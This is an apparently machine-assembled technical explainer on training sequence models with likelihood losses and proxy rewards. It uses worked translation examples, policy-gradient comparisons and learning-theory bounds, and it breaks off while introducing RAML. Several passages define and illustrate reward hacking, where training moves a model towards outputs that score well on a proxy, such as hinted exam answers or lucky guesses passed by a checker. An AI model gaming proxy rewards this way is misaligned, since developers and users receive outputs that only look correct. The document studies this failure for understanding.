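# Training sequence models on proxy rewards: why a good-looking training set can give bad optimisation targets

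## Sequence models, training pairs and rewards

A sequence model is a computer program that takes in one string of symbols and produces another, usually one small piece at a time. Examples include machine translators, speech recognisers and the large language models behind most chatbots. A common way to train one is to collect inputs, pair each with a single output that counts as the best answer, and adjust the model until those outputs become likely. Developers hope that a model which copies good outputs will also do well by the standard people care about, such as a faithful translation or a useful reply. This is reasonable when the outputs are good by that standard. But developers very often use an approximate score, or proxy reward, to pick the outputs, and a training set can look excellent by such a score and still give the model a bad target.

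### From tokens to a likelihood loss

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model takes the input and the tokens it has already produced, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole output:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\times\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\times\cdots\times\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,\,y_{<T})$$

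Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is an output of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) uses the same formula for translation, summarisation and dialogue. In dialogue, $x$ is the conversation so far and $y$ is the next reply. The paper calls $\pi_\theta$ a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the rewards its actions earn. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation in the same terms, with the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the finished output as the trajectory.

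Suppose a translation model receives the German sentence "Der Vertrag gilt nicht für Mieter", and each English word is one token. If the model gives the seven words of "The contract does not apply to tenants" the probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.7, 0.95, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.7 in turn, the probability of the sentence is their product, about 0.19 (leaving out the marker that ends the output). The other 0.81 is spread over all the other outputs the model could write. For a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and outputs of 100 tokens, Kreutzer and colleagues count 30,000<sup>100</sup> possible outputs, of which very few are valid translations of any source text.

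Training pairs help the model find those few. A training pair consists of an input and its reference output, the one that the training set treats as the best answer. With $y^*$ for the reference output and $D$ for the set of pairs, likelihood training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y^*)\in D}\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=-\sum_{(x,y^*)\in D}\;\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t})$$

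The loss for the sentence above is −log 0.19, or about 1.66. The word "contract", with probability 0.6, contributes 0.51 of that, and "not", with probability 0.95, contributes only 0.05, so "contract" has the most room to rise. The probabilities for any one position add up to one, so raising the probability of "contract" takes probability away from other words, including "agreement", which would have done nearly as well.

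Each term in the loss conditions on the earlier tokens of the reference output, regardless of what the model would have written. This saves compute because the model doesn't have to generate text during training. But the model gets no practice continuing its own partial outputs. Zhao and colleagues call this the approach's main structural weakness, because errors that appear only in the model's own continuations may go uncorrected.

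Likelihood training on pairs is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the model has already been pretrained on a large body of general text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the loss function is the same in both stages. The data and some of the settings differ. For SFT, developers mask the input so that only the output tokens count towards the loss, and they use a lower learning rate. OLMo 2, an open language model, was pretrained with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and fine-tuned with one of 1 × 10⁻⁵.

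This loss already differed from the goal in the mid-2010s, when developers trained neural translation and speech systems on likelihood but judged translations by BLEU and transcripts by word error rate. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference, and word error rate counts the word edits that separate a transcript from the correct one. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) described the practice as hoping that likelihood would be a good surrogate for the task's own score. Developers used likelihood because it splits into one easy term per token, whereas task scores like these are almost never differentiable, so ordinary gradient training cannot use them directly.

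### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward of an output is how good it is by the standard people care about. Some papers, including *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), call it the gold reward. It is usually expensive to measure because a competent person has to examine the output. A proxy reward is a cheaper score used in its place, such as an automatic metric, a test result, a prediction from a model trained on human judgements, or a user's rating.

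*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) gives a very clear example. In one of its environments, a language model answers multiple-choice exam questions, some of which come with a hint. On those questions, the proxy reward is 1 for the hinted answer and the true reward is 1 only for the correct answer, so the two differ whenever the hint is wrong. Few real cases are this clear, because the "true" reward in an experiment is often just a better proxy. Elsewhere in the paper, for example, GPT-5 judges parts of the "true" reward and a smaller language model, GPT-5-mini, judges the proxy.

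This example compares two models that assign different probabilities to four candidate translations of the German sentence. The true rewards and the probabilities are invented.

| Candidate | True reward | Word edits from A | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "The contract does not apply to tenants" (the reference) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B. "The agreement does not cover tenants" | 0.95 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
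| C. "The contract applies to tenants" | 0.1 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| D. "I don't know" | 0 | 7 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

B is a good paraphrase. C means the opposite of the German. An obvious proxy that takes little compute is negative edit distance. Edit distance is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the candidate into the reference, and the minus sign makes higher scores better. Turning A into B means replacing "contract" with "agreement" and "apply" with "cover", then dropping "to". Turning A into C means dropping "does" and "not" and replacing "apply" with "applies". Both take three edits, so the proxy gives B and C the same score. Norouzi and colleagues used negative edit distance as the reward in their experiments and built training targets from it.

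The expected reward of a model is the average reward of its outputs, with each output weighted by how often the model produces it:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

Model 1 has an expected true reward of 0.88 and Model 2 of about 0.50. Half of Model 2's translations wrongly tell tenants that a contract binds them. Yet both models have the same likelihood loss, −log 0.40 ≈ 0.92, because the loss depends only on the probability of A. They also have the same expected proxy reward, −2.0, so neither measure gives a developer a reason to prefer Model 1.

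Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe such a failure in two ways. First, a proxy is misspecified when it does not preserve the true reward's ranking. Edit distance fails this test because it gives B and C the same score, although B's true reward is clearly higher. Second, the proxy gap is the true reward minus the proxy reward for a given output. Ranking is the safer test because the gap depends on the units. In the example, edit distance runs from −7 to 0 and the true reward from 0 to 1, so subtracting one from the other means little. Reward models trained on pairwise human preferences have a similar problem. Lambert points out that in the standard version only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score would change every gap but not the model's predictions.

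Reward hacking occurs when training moves probability towards outputs that score well on the proxy without earning the true reward. A translator that switched from B to C would do no worse on edit distance but would lose 0.85 in true reward.

### The likelihood gradient and the policy gradient

A developer who has a reward function can also train on it directly. For a single input the expected reward is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. Differentiating it gives a sum over all outputs of $r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and no computer can go through 30,000<sup>100</sup> terms. The way out is the identity $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. It turns the sum back into an average over the model's own outputs, which a developer can estimate by drawing a few samples and scoring them. The reward enters only as a number, so it need not be differentiable. This estimate is the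 policy gradient, and it looks a lot like the gradient of likelihood training:

| | Likelihood training | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the update | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\big]$ | $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$ |
| Source of the outputs | the training set | the model itself |
| Weight on each output | 1 | its reward |

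In practice, developers subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each weight. Lambert shows that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the gradient estimate less noisy. For Model 1, whose average true reward is 0.88, the weights become +0.12 for A, +0.07 for B, −0.78 for C and −0.88 for D. The update therefore encourages A and the good paraphrase, B, and discourages D and the reversed meaning, C. If edit distance replaces the true reward, the weights become +2 for A, −1 for B, −1 for C and −5 for D, so the update discourages the good paraphrase as much as the reversed meaning.

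Norouzi and colleagues point out three problems with the policy gradient: its estimates are noisy, rewards can be so rare that an untrained model may never find one, and training requires repeated sampling from a model that keeps changing. All the earlier attempts they knew of to optimise a reward directly had started from a model already trained by maximum likelihood. Language models are usually trained in the same order, with SFT first and reinforcement learning after it.

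Several recent papers treat likelihood training as a special case of the policy gradient. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) it is a policy gradient with a fixed set of outputs and a weight that is always 1. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, go further and derive both from one objective, which needs one more definition. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

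$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it depends on the direction. Let $P$ put all its probability on the reference A, and let $Q$ be Model 1. Then the divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is −log 0.40, which is the likelihood loss. The divergence from $Q$ to $P$ is infinite, because Model 1 sometimes produces B, C and D, which have zero probability under $P$. Likelihood training uses the first direction, which penalises a model for giving low probability to outputs in the data. The penalty that usually keeps a language model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning uses the second, which discourages the model from producing outputs that the starting model would rarely produce.

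Lv and colleagues maximise the expected reward minus $\mu$ times the KL divergence from the training outputs to the model, where $\mu$ sets how much the data count. The gradient of this objective is the policy gradient plus $\mu$ times the likelihood gradient. They conclude that the two kinds of training can share one loss "without intrinsic conflict". The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that the two terms agree on any particular training set. If a translator had overlooked the "nicht" and the data gave C as the reference, the likelihood term would push the model towards C while a true-reward term pushed it away.

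That is a reward-to-data mismatch, a gap between the outputs in the training data and the outputs that earn high reward. It can arise even without a proxy, because likelihood training uses no reward. A correct reference can leave a milder mismatch, because a pair that records A contains no information about B, which has a reward of 0.95.

### Where the reference outputs come from

The size of the mismatch depends on where the reference output came from. The oldest source is people. Translation requires trained translators, and Kreutzer and colleagues cite their cost as a reason correct outputs may be too expensive to collect. According to Lambert, the recipe in use when ChatGPT appeared began with about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. A human reference reflects what the writer was trying to do, which is normally to give a correct and natural answer within the instructions and the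 time available. Of the usual sources, human writing is closest to the true reward, but it typically provides only one answer when many would be acceptable.

Developers can instead train on outputs from a stronger model, which is called distillation. The open Tülu 3 recipe fine-tunes on about a million examples, most of them synthetic, from a mix of models that includes GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert thinks distillation has largely replaced human-written answers in instruction data, because strong models now write better answers than most people can supply at scale, except on the hardest reasoning problems. Such outputs optimise for probability under the stronger model, known as the teacher. Kim and Rush's 2016 method does this explicitly by searching for a single output to which the teacher assigns high probability, then training the student on it as if it were the only answer. If the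 teacher habitually gets a construction wrong, the wrong version is the likely one, and the student learns it.

A third source is filtered model output. A model generates several outputs, a score ranks them, and only the best go into the training set (keeping the top one of n is called best-of-n). In the Google Translate Research Team's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 128 translations of each selected source text, and MetricX 24-QE, a learned metric that needs no reference translation, chose among them. For mathematics and code, the filter may be an answer checker or a set of unit tests. In every case the outputs are selected for their score, so they are only as good as the filter. Wang and colleagues give the example of a checker that looks only at final answers and therefore passes both sound derivations and lucky guesses with invented reasoning.

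Users of a deployed system supply the fourth kind. The system logs what it showed and how people reacted, and developers treat the outputs that met with approval as good ones. Approval may be an explicit rating or may be inferred from behaviour. Kreutzer and colleagues mention copying or sharing a translation unchanged as a possible positive sign and correcting it as a negative one, and they warn that such signals can be noisy. Training on these outputs optimises for what pleased the people who saw them, and only among the outputs that the logging policy (the system running at the time) showed. A user who reads no German may well copy "The contract applies to tenants" without correcting it.

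One training set can draw on several of these sources. The fine-tuning data for TranslateGemma combined filtered Gemini translations with human translations for languages with less data, and 30% of the mixture was general instruction-following data. A training pair contains only an input and an output, so the likelihood loss treats a translator's careful sentence the same way as the output a metric scored highest among 128 candidates.

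## What training on best outputs assumes

Minimising the likelihood loss is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the exact reference output and 0 for everything else. The paraphrase B, "The agreement does not cover tenants", therefore scores 0, the same as D, "I don't know". Likelihood training still often works well. To understand when it should, researchers have related its loss to expected reward and worked out how many examples it needs.

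### The 0/1 reward in the likelihood gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the likelihood gradient as an average over the model's own outputs, which is the form of the policy gradient. For one input with reference output $y^*$:

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf 1[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\;\mathbf 1[y=y^*]\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

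The symbol $\mathbf 1[y=y^*]$ equals 1 when the output matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Only the $y=y^*$ term of the sum is nonzero, and its two probabilities cancel, leaving the left-hand side. The right-hand side is a policy gradient in which exact match is the reward and each output has an extra weight of 1 divided by its probability.

The table applies this to Model 1, with A as the reference. As before, each weight is the reward minus the model's average reward, which is 0.88 for the true reward and 0.40 for exact match. Likelihood training multiplies the exact-match weights by 1/0.40, or 2.5.

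| Candidate | Probability under Model 1 | Policy gradient, true reward | Policy gradient, exact match | Likelihood training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The reference | 0.40 | +0.12 | +0.60 | +1.5 |
| B. Good paraphrase | 0.50 | +0.07 | −0.40 | −1.0 |
| C. Reversed meaning | 0.05 | −0.78 | −0.40 | −1.0 |
| D. "I don't know" | 0.05 | −0.88 | −0.40 | −1.0 |

In practice B does worse than C. Each weight acts in proportion to how often the model produces the output, and Model 1 produces B ten times as often as C. If the model stored a separate adjustable score for each candidate, one small training step would lower B's score ten times as much as C's, so the good paraphrase would become less likely relative to the reversed meaning. Real models don't store separate scores, and B shares the words "does not" and "tenants" with A, so learning to produce those words after this German sentence may make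 B more likely too. The 0/1 reward therefore describes the target of training correctly but doesn't determine how a network will generalise from it.

The extra weight, 1/probability, helps when the model has not yet learned to produce a correct reference. If the model gives the reference a probability of 0.001, reinforcement learning with exact match as its reward would sample it about once in a thousand tries and learn almost nothing from the rest. The weight of 1,000 exactly compensates for this. Likelihood training can therefore start from an untrained model, while the policy gradient, as Norouzi and colleagues warned, may never find a reward. But the weight is just as large when the reference is unlikely because it is wrong.

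Wu and colleagues blame this weight for unstable training and for overfitting to rare references. However, the likelihood gradient doesn't explode at the level of token scores. For a single token with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to the token's score is $1-p$, which never exceeds 1. The exact-match policy gradient is $p(1-p)$. The two are close at $p=0.9$, where they are 0.1 and 0.09, but at $p=0.001$ they are 0.999 and about 0.001. The likelihood gradient is therefore largest for the tokens with the lowest probability under the model, where the policy gradient is close to zero.

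There is some evidence that this matters. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model built for mathematics, on 100,000 worked solutions. Its accuracy rose from 40.1% to 54.0% on Math500, a set of competition-style problems, but fell from 6.7% to 2.5% on the much harder AIME 2024 exam. When they cancelled the weight by multiplying each token's loss by its probability, both scores rose above the original model's, to 68.2% and 8.6%. Relying on the model's own probabilities was reasonable because it had already learned a lot of mathematics, but it would be less reasonable for a model learning a new language.

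### A lower bound on expected reward

The same loss can be interpreted more favourably when the data are filtered. Suppose a data source $\pi_0$, such as an earlier model, produces outputs, and a filter $R(x,y)$ scores each one 1 (keep) or 0 (discard). Qin and Springenberg (2025) show in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that SFT on the outputs that pass maximises a lower bound on the model's expected score under the filter. They build on older results from robotics and reinforcement learning.

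The derivation has two steps. First, rewrite the expected score as an average over the data source instead of the model:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_0}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\,R(x,y)\Big]$$

This requires that the model never produces an output that the source could not have produced. (If it does, the right-hand side misses those outputs. Since no output has a negative score, the lower bound still holds, but it gives the model no credit for them.) Second, use the fact that $z\ge 1+\log z$ for every positive $z$, with equality only at $z=1$. Put the ratio of the two probabilities in place of $z$:

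$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_0}\Big[R(x,y)\Big(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big)\Big]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[R(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\text{constant}$$

The constant does not depend on $\theta$. Because $R$ is 0 for every discarded output, the remaining term is the average log-likelihood of the outputs that passed, multiplied by the pass rate. Maximising this term is SFT on the filtered data.

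The bound is exact when the model equals the data source, because every ratio is then 1, and it loosens as the model moves away from the source. Qin and Springenberg illustrate the consequence with two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left lever does so half the time. A data source pulls each lever equally often, and the filter keeps only the rewarded pulls. Twice as many right pulls as left pulls survive, so a model trained on them pulls right two thirds of the time. Its average reward is 5/6, better than the source's 3/4 but below the 1 it would get by always pulling right.

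Putting their numbers into the formula shows where the bound goes wrong:

| Probability of pulling right | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the data source) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.67 (after SFT) | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −∞ |

The lower bound peaks at two thirds, although the expected reward keeps rising past that point. SFT stops there because the filtered data contain successful left pulls, and a model that never pulls left would give them a probability of zero. The failed left pulls would have shown that the left lever is worse, but the filter removed them. The answer checker that Wang and colleagues describe has the same effect on a language model. It passes lucky guesses, which make up half of the guesses on true-or-false questions, so the next model learns to guess some of the time.

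Repeating the process with data generated by the new model improves the result. The filter again keeps every right pull and half of the left ones, so the odds in favour of the right lever double each round. The expected reward rises from 0.83 to 0.90 to 0.94 and approaches 1. This is how Qin and Springenberg interpret ReST, a family of methods that alternate between generating and filtering data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) likewise argues that, within a single round, an objective without negative examples keeps the model near the source of its data, which limits progress until someone draws new samples.

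The bound applies to whatever score the filter uses. If the filter keeps translations that users copied without correcting, then $J$ is the rate at which users copy translations without correcting them, and SFT raises a lower bound on that rate. The derivation doesn't connect this rate to the true reward.

### How many examples copying needs

The lower bound assumes unlimited data. Learning theory deals with a finite number of examples, and it starts by asking which policies the learner is choosing among. Call this set the policy class, $\Pi$, and call whoever or whatever wrote the training outputs the demonstrator. Suppose that the demonstrator's own policy is in $\Pi$, that there are $m$ training pairs, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the demonstrator's outputs are always optimal, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the policy with the highest likelihood satisfies

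$$\text{demonstrator's expected reward}-\text{learner's expected reward}\;\le\;\frac{6\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, prove this version, drawing on Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* ("behaviour cloning" is the name for likelihood training in robotics).

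The proof relies on a measure of distance between distributions, the squared Hellinger distance:

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_z\big(\sqrt{P(z)}-\sqrt{Q(z)}\big)^2$$

A standard result is that maximum likelihood brings the learner within $6\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/m$ of the demonstrator by this measure. An optimal demonstrator gives every suboptimal output zero probability, so each one contributes exactly the learner's probability to the sum. The learner's total probability of a suboptimal output therefore can't exceed the distance, and each such output lowers the reward by at most 1.

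This argument fails for an imperfect demonstrator, because it gives some bad outputs positive probability. For an arbitrary demonstrator, the loss in reward is bounded only by the square root of the same quantity. With a million policies and $\delta=0.01$, bringing the loss below 0.05 takes about 2,300 examples from an optimal demonstrator, but about 46,000 from an arbitrary one. For demonstrators in between, Joshi and colleagues give a bound that moves smoothly from the first rate to the second as the demonstrator gets worse.

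These figures show how the number of examples required scales, but they don't predict how many a real model needs. According to Joshi and colleagues, the logarithm of the size of a class of networks grows with the number of parameters, by up to 32 bits per parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, the bound would require more than two trillion examples to bring the loss in reward below the same 0.05, yet developers successfully fine-tune such models on thousands. Pretraining presumably supplies much of the information that the bound assumes must come from these examples.

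Foster and colleagues also address the worry that when a model is trained only on reference prefixes, one early error will lead to many more. Earlier analyses found that the loss in reward could grow with output length even when the total available reward was fixed. By that estimate, a reply of 100 tokens might need 100 times as many examples. Foster and colleagues show that this extra factor arises because those analyses measured error one step at a time. The logarithmic loss controls the probability of the whole sequence. As a result, the number of examples need not grow with length if the demonstrator is deterministic and all steps share one network, as in a language model. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the imitating models worse. Their simplified tests on text generation mostly showed the same pattern, though less clearly.

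This result weakens Zhao and colleagues' objection but doesn't remove it, because the result assumes that the policy class contains the demonstrator. A model that can't represent its demonstrator will make errors that more data won't correct. Foster and colleagues themselves think that the instability people report in practice is probably real and that current theory is too coarse to explain it.

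### A simple standard and a complicated demonstrator

Joshi and colleagues assume that the true reward belongs to a small set of candidate rewards, the reward class $\mathcal R$, and let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. They argue that this is a better assumption than a small policy class, which requires a developer to model exactly how the demonstrator behaves, for example which of many correct proofs a particular student would write and in what words. What makes a proof correct may be much simpler to model.

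The two assumptions can differ enormously. If 1,000 questions have two correct answers each, there is one true reward but 2<sup>1000</sup> ways to choose one correct answer per question. A learner that knows the reward can answer correctly without examples, while one that must reproduce a particular demonstrator's choices has to see nearly every question. Joshi and colleagues show that when the demonstrator is always correct, a small reward class is the strictly weaker assumption.

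Likelihood training can fail under it. In their more convincing counterexample there is a single question, and the learner considers two accounts of which answers are correct. Here is the case with 20 possible answers:

- Under the first account, ten answers are correct: one called $y^*$ and nine others, $a_1$ to $a_9$.
- Under the second account, eleven answers are correct: $y^*$ and ten others, $b_1$ to $b_{10}$.

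The second account is true, and the demonstrator always answers $y^*$, which is correct under both. To keep the policy class as small as the reward class, the learner considers only two policies, each of which picks uniformly among the answers that its account treats as correct. The first policy gives $y^*$ a probability of 1/10 and the second gives it 1/11. After $m$ examples the likelihoods are $(1/10)^m$ and $(1/11)^m$, so maximum likelihood always chooses the first policy. That policy is right only when it produces $y^*$, which is 10% of the time. More data widens the gap, and after 100 examples the first policy's likelihood is nearly 14,000 times the second's. If each account treats more answers as correct, the success rate can be arbitrarily close to zero, even though every training output was correct.

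A language model need not be restricted to those two policies. It could learn to output $y^*$ and be right every time. But if every policy that is correct under some account is allowed, the model can fit the training set perfectly and still get most questions wrong. Suppose each question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one account only 0 is ever correct, and under the other both always are. The first account is true, so the demonstrator always answers 0. A policy that answers 0 to every question in the training set and 1 to every other question has the highest possible likelihood. With 1,000 training examples and 100,000 equally common questions, that policy is right at most 1% of the time.

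This example is weaker because the policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood, and a neural network would very probably find that one. The failure needs an unlucky choice among tied policies. But the likelihood loss does not distinguish between them, so the outcome depends on how the network generalises. The two counterexamples show that likelihood training needs a policy class rich enough to contain the demonstrator but not so rich that the training data leave the answers to unseen questions undetermined. Pretrained models often seem to meet both conditions, but no theorem guarantees that they do.

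### A learner that hedges between rewards

Joshi and colleagues also give a learner that succeeds with a small reward class. It never tries to match the demonstrator. It keeps a weight for every candidate reward, all starting at 1, and processes the training pairs in order. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the demonstrator is always correct, it does the following for each pair:

1. For each possible answer, add up the weights of the candidate rewards under which the answer is correct, and give the answer with the highest total.
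2. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and set the weight to zero for every candidate under which that answer is wrong.
3. Double the weight of every candidate under which the demonstrator's answer is correct but the learner's own answer is wrong.

The learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal R|$ mistakes, even though it never finds out whether its own answers were correct. The total weight never rises, because the learner chooses the answer with the most weight behind it, so doubling adds no more weight than step 2 removes. The true reward's weight never drops to zero and doubles with each mistake, so after $M$ mistakes it is $2^M$, which can't exceed the starting total of $|\mathcal R|$. With a million candidate rewards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many questions it faces or how many correct answers each one has.

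The learner gets both counterexamples right immediately. In the example with 20 answers, $y^*$ is correct under both accounts of what is correct, so it has a total weight of 2, while every other answer has at most 1. In the example with two answers, answer 0 has a weight of 2 and answer 1 has a weight of 1. The learner does well because it favours answers that are correct under many accounts, whereas maximum likelihood favours accounts with few acceptable answers.

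Without the doubling, a plain majority vote among the candidates still consistent with the data also learns eventually, but it can make a number of mistakes proportional to $|\mathcal R|$, which could mean hundreds of thousands for a million candidates.

Joshi and colleagues turn this into an ordinary trained model by running the procedure once over the $m$ training pairs, saving the policy from each step, and answering new questions with a randomly chosen one. With optimal demonstrations, the resulting error is of order $\log|\mathcal R|/m$. Nobody can yet run this procedure on a large language model. A direct implementation stores a weight for every candidate reward, so its memory and running time grow exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward model. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version, and the choice of reward class, as open problems. Their result proves that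 copying is not the only way to learn from demonstrations, but it does not yet give developers a replacement for SFT.

Their learner also needs more examples when the demonstrations are imperfect. Coming within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's reward takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples for an arbitrary demonstrator, compared with $1/\varepsilon$ for an optimal one. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that no learner that gives one answer can avoid this in general. Their example has one question with two possible answers, one of them correct. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the demonstrator gives the correct answer 52% of the time. A learner that guesses is right only 50% of the time, which isn't close enough, so it has to learn which answer the demonstrator slightly prefers. Telling 52% from 48% reliably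 takes a few thousand examples.

If the learner may give two answers and receive the score of the better one, it can give both and skip the estimation. Chakraborty and Ma show that allowing two or more answers brings the requirement back to order $1/\varepsilon$, no matter how poor the demonstrator is. But this scoring rule assumes that someone can identify the better answer, and if a proxy makes that choice, the difficulty moves from training to selection.

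### When copying suffices and when reinforcement learning still helps

The counterexamples are worst cases, and copying often does very well. Qin and Springenberg's comparison of published results includes s1.1, a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully selected reasoning traces from a stronger model. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 56.7%, or from 8 of the 30 questions to 17. A model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 on 800,000 examples scored 72.6%, while R1 itself, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, scored 79.8%. So copying recovered most of R1's score without any reward model or sampling during training. In these cases the demonstrator was strong, the outputs were plentiful or very well chosen, and correctness could be checked by a standard that matched what the developers wanted.

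It may then seem odd that developers use reinforcement learning at all when a reward model is the only source of reward. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies this question for human preference data, in which people say which of two outputs they prefer. Developers can train the policy directly on these comparisons, or they can fit a reward model to them and then train the policy on its own outputs, scored by the reward model. The second method can't add information about what people want, because the reward model is trained only on the same comparisons. The paper proves that both methods produce the same policy if the optimisation is exact and the reward models and policies can express the same set of rewards.

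In practice the two routes give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts by both routes, with the same starting model, settings and number of training steps. Both routes used direct preference optimisation (DPO), an algorithm that raises the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones. The direct route applied DPO to the human comparisons. In the other, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on those comparisons ranked them, and DPO used the best and worst as a new pair. The second route consistently produced better summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. It also improved models that had already finished direct training, with no new human data.

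Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that checking an output is often easier than producing one. In their maze example, a learner needs only a few paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall to learn what counts as success. To learn the best policy directly, it needs to know which way to turn at every cell. When the reward is simpler than the policy, a reward model can learn it from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning then computes the policy from that reward. This limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while direct training has to search through all policies.

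Two results from Swamy and colleagues support this. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging these summaries is simpler than writing them. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the reward-model version hardly improved its results, which counts against the idea that extra samples help simply by making the optimisation easier. They acknowledge that their case still rests mostly on elimination, since they tested several explanations and found the least evidence against this one. The experiments cover one task and use preference pairs instead of single references, although they argue that the same reasoning applies to SFT.

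This fits well with Joshi and colleagues' theory, since both rest on the idea that the standard for a good output can be simpler than the behaviour of whoever produced the examples. It is easy to check that a translation of "Der Vertrag gilt nicht für Mieter" keeps the negation, and much harder to predict which of many acceptable sentences a particular translator would write. But a learned reward model is a proxy, and the argument helps only if the simple rule the model learns is the right one. A reward model that has learned to give fluent English high scores would also be simple, and reinforcement learning would optimise for fluency just as efficiently.

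### The assumptions

Likelihood training on best outputs is a sound way to earn true reward under these conditions:

1. The outputs are near-optimal. The guarantees compare the model with its demonstrator, so a perfect copy of a translator whose work earns 0.6 also earns 0.6. Imperfect outputs can also greatly increase the number of examples needed to match even that.
2. The data have enough coverage. The training inputs have to resemble the ones the model will meet in use, or its behaviour there depends on how it happens to generalise. With filtered data, the source must also produce good outputs often enough for the filter to find them, since a filter can't keep a translation that nobody wrote.
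3. The model can fit the outputs. Its policy class has to contain something close to the demonstrator, including the mixture of habits that results when many translators or several models supply the references. A model that can't represent this mixture may settle on a policy that makes the data likely and still gives mostly wrong answers.
4. The standard that selected the outputs matches the true reward. The lower bound and the error bounds hold for any reward, so they hold equally well for a bad proxy. If a metric had chosen C as the best translation of the German sentence, a model could satisfy the other three conditions with respect to that metric, reach a very low loss and tell every tenant that the contract applies to them.

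## Putting reward into the targets and their weights

A developer who has a score that rewards good paraphrases can use it in likelihood training, without switching to the policy gradient. One method, reward augmented maximum likelihood (RAML), puts the score into the targets, so the model trains on many outputs and sees higher-scoring ones more often. Other methods keep the references as targets and change the weight of each reference or of each token within it. Most recent weighting methods use the model's own probabilities instead of an outside score. They assume that outputs to which the model already gives high probability tend to be better, which holds in some subjects but fails badly in others.

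### Spreading the target by reward

Norouzi and colleagues, who introduced RAML, replace the single reference with a distribution over all outputs, the exponentiated payoff distribution:

$$q(y\mid y^*)=\frac{\exp\{r(y,y^*)/\tau\}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\exp\{r(y,y^*)/\tau\}$$

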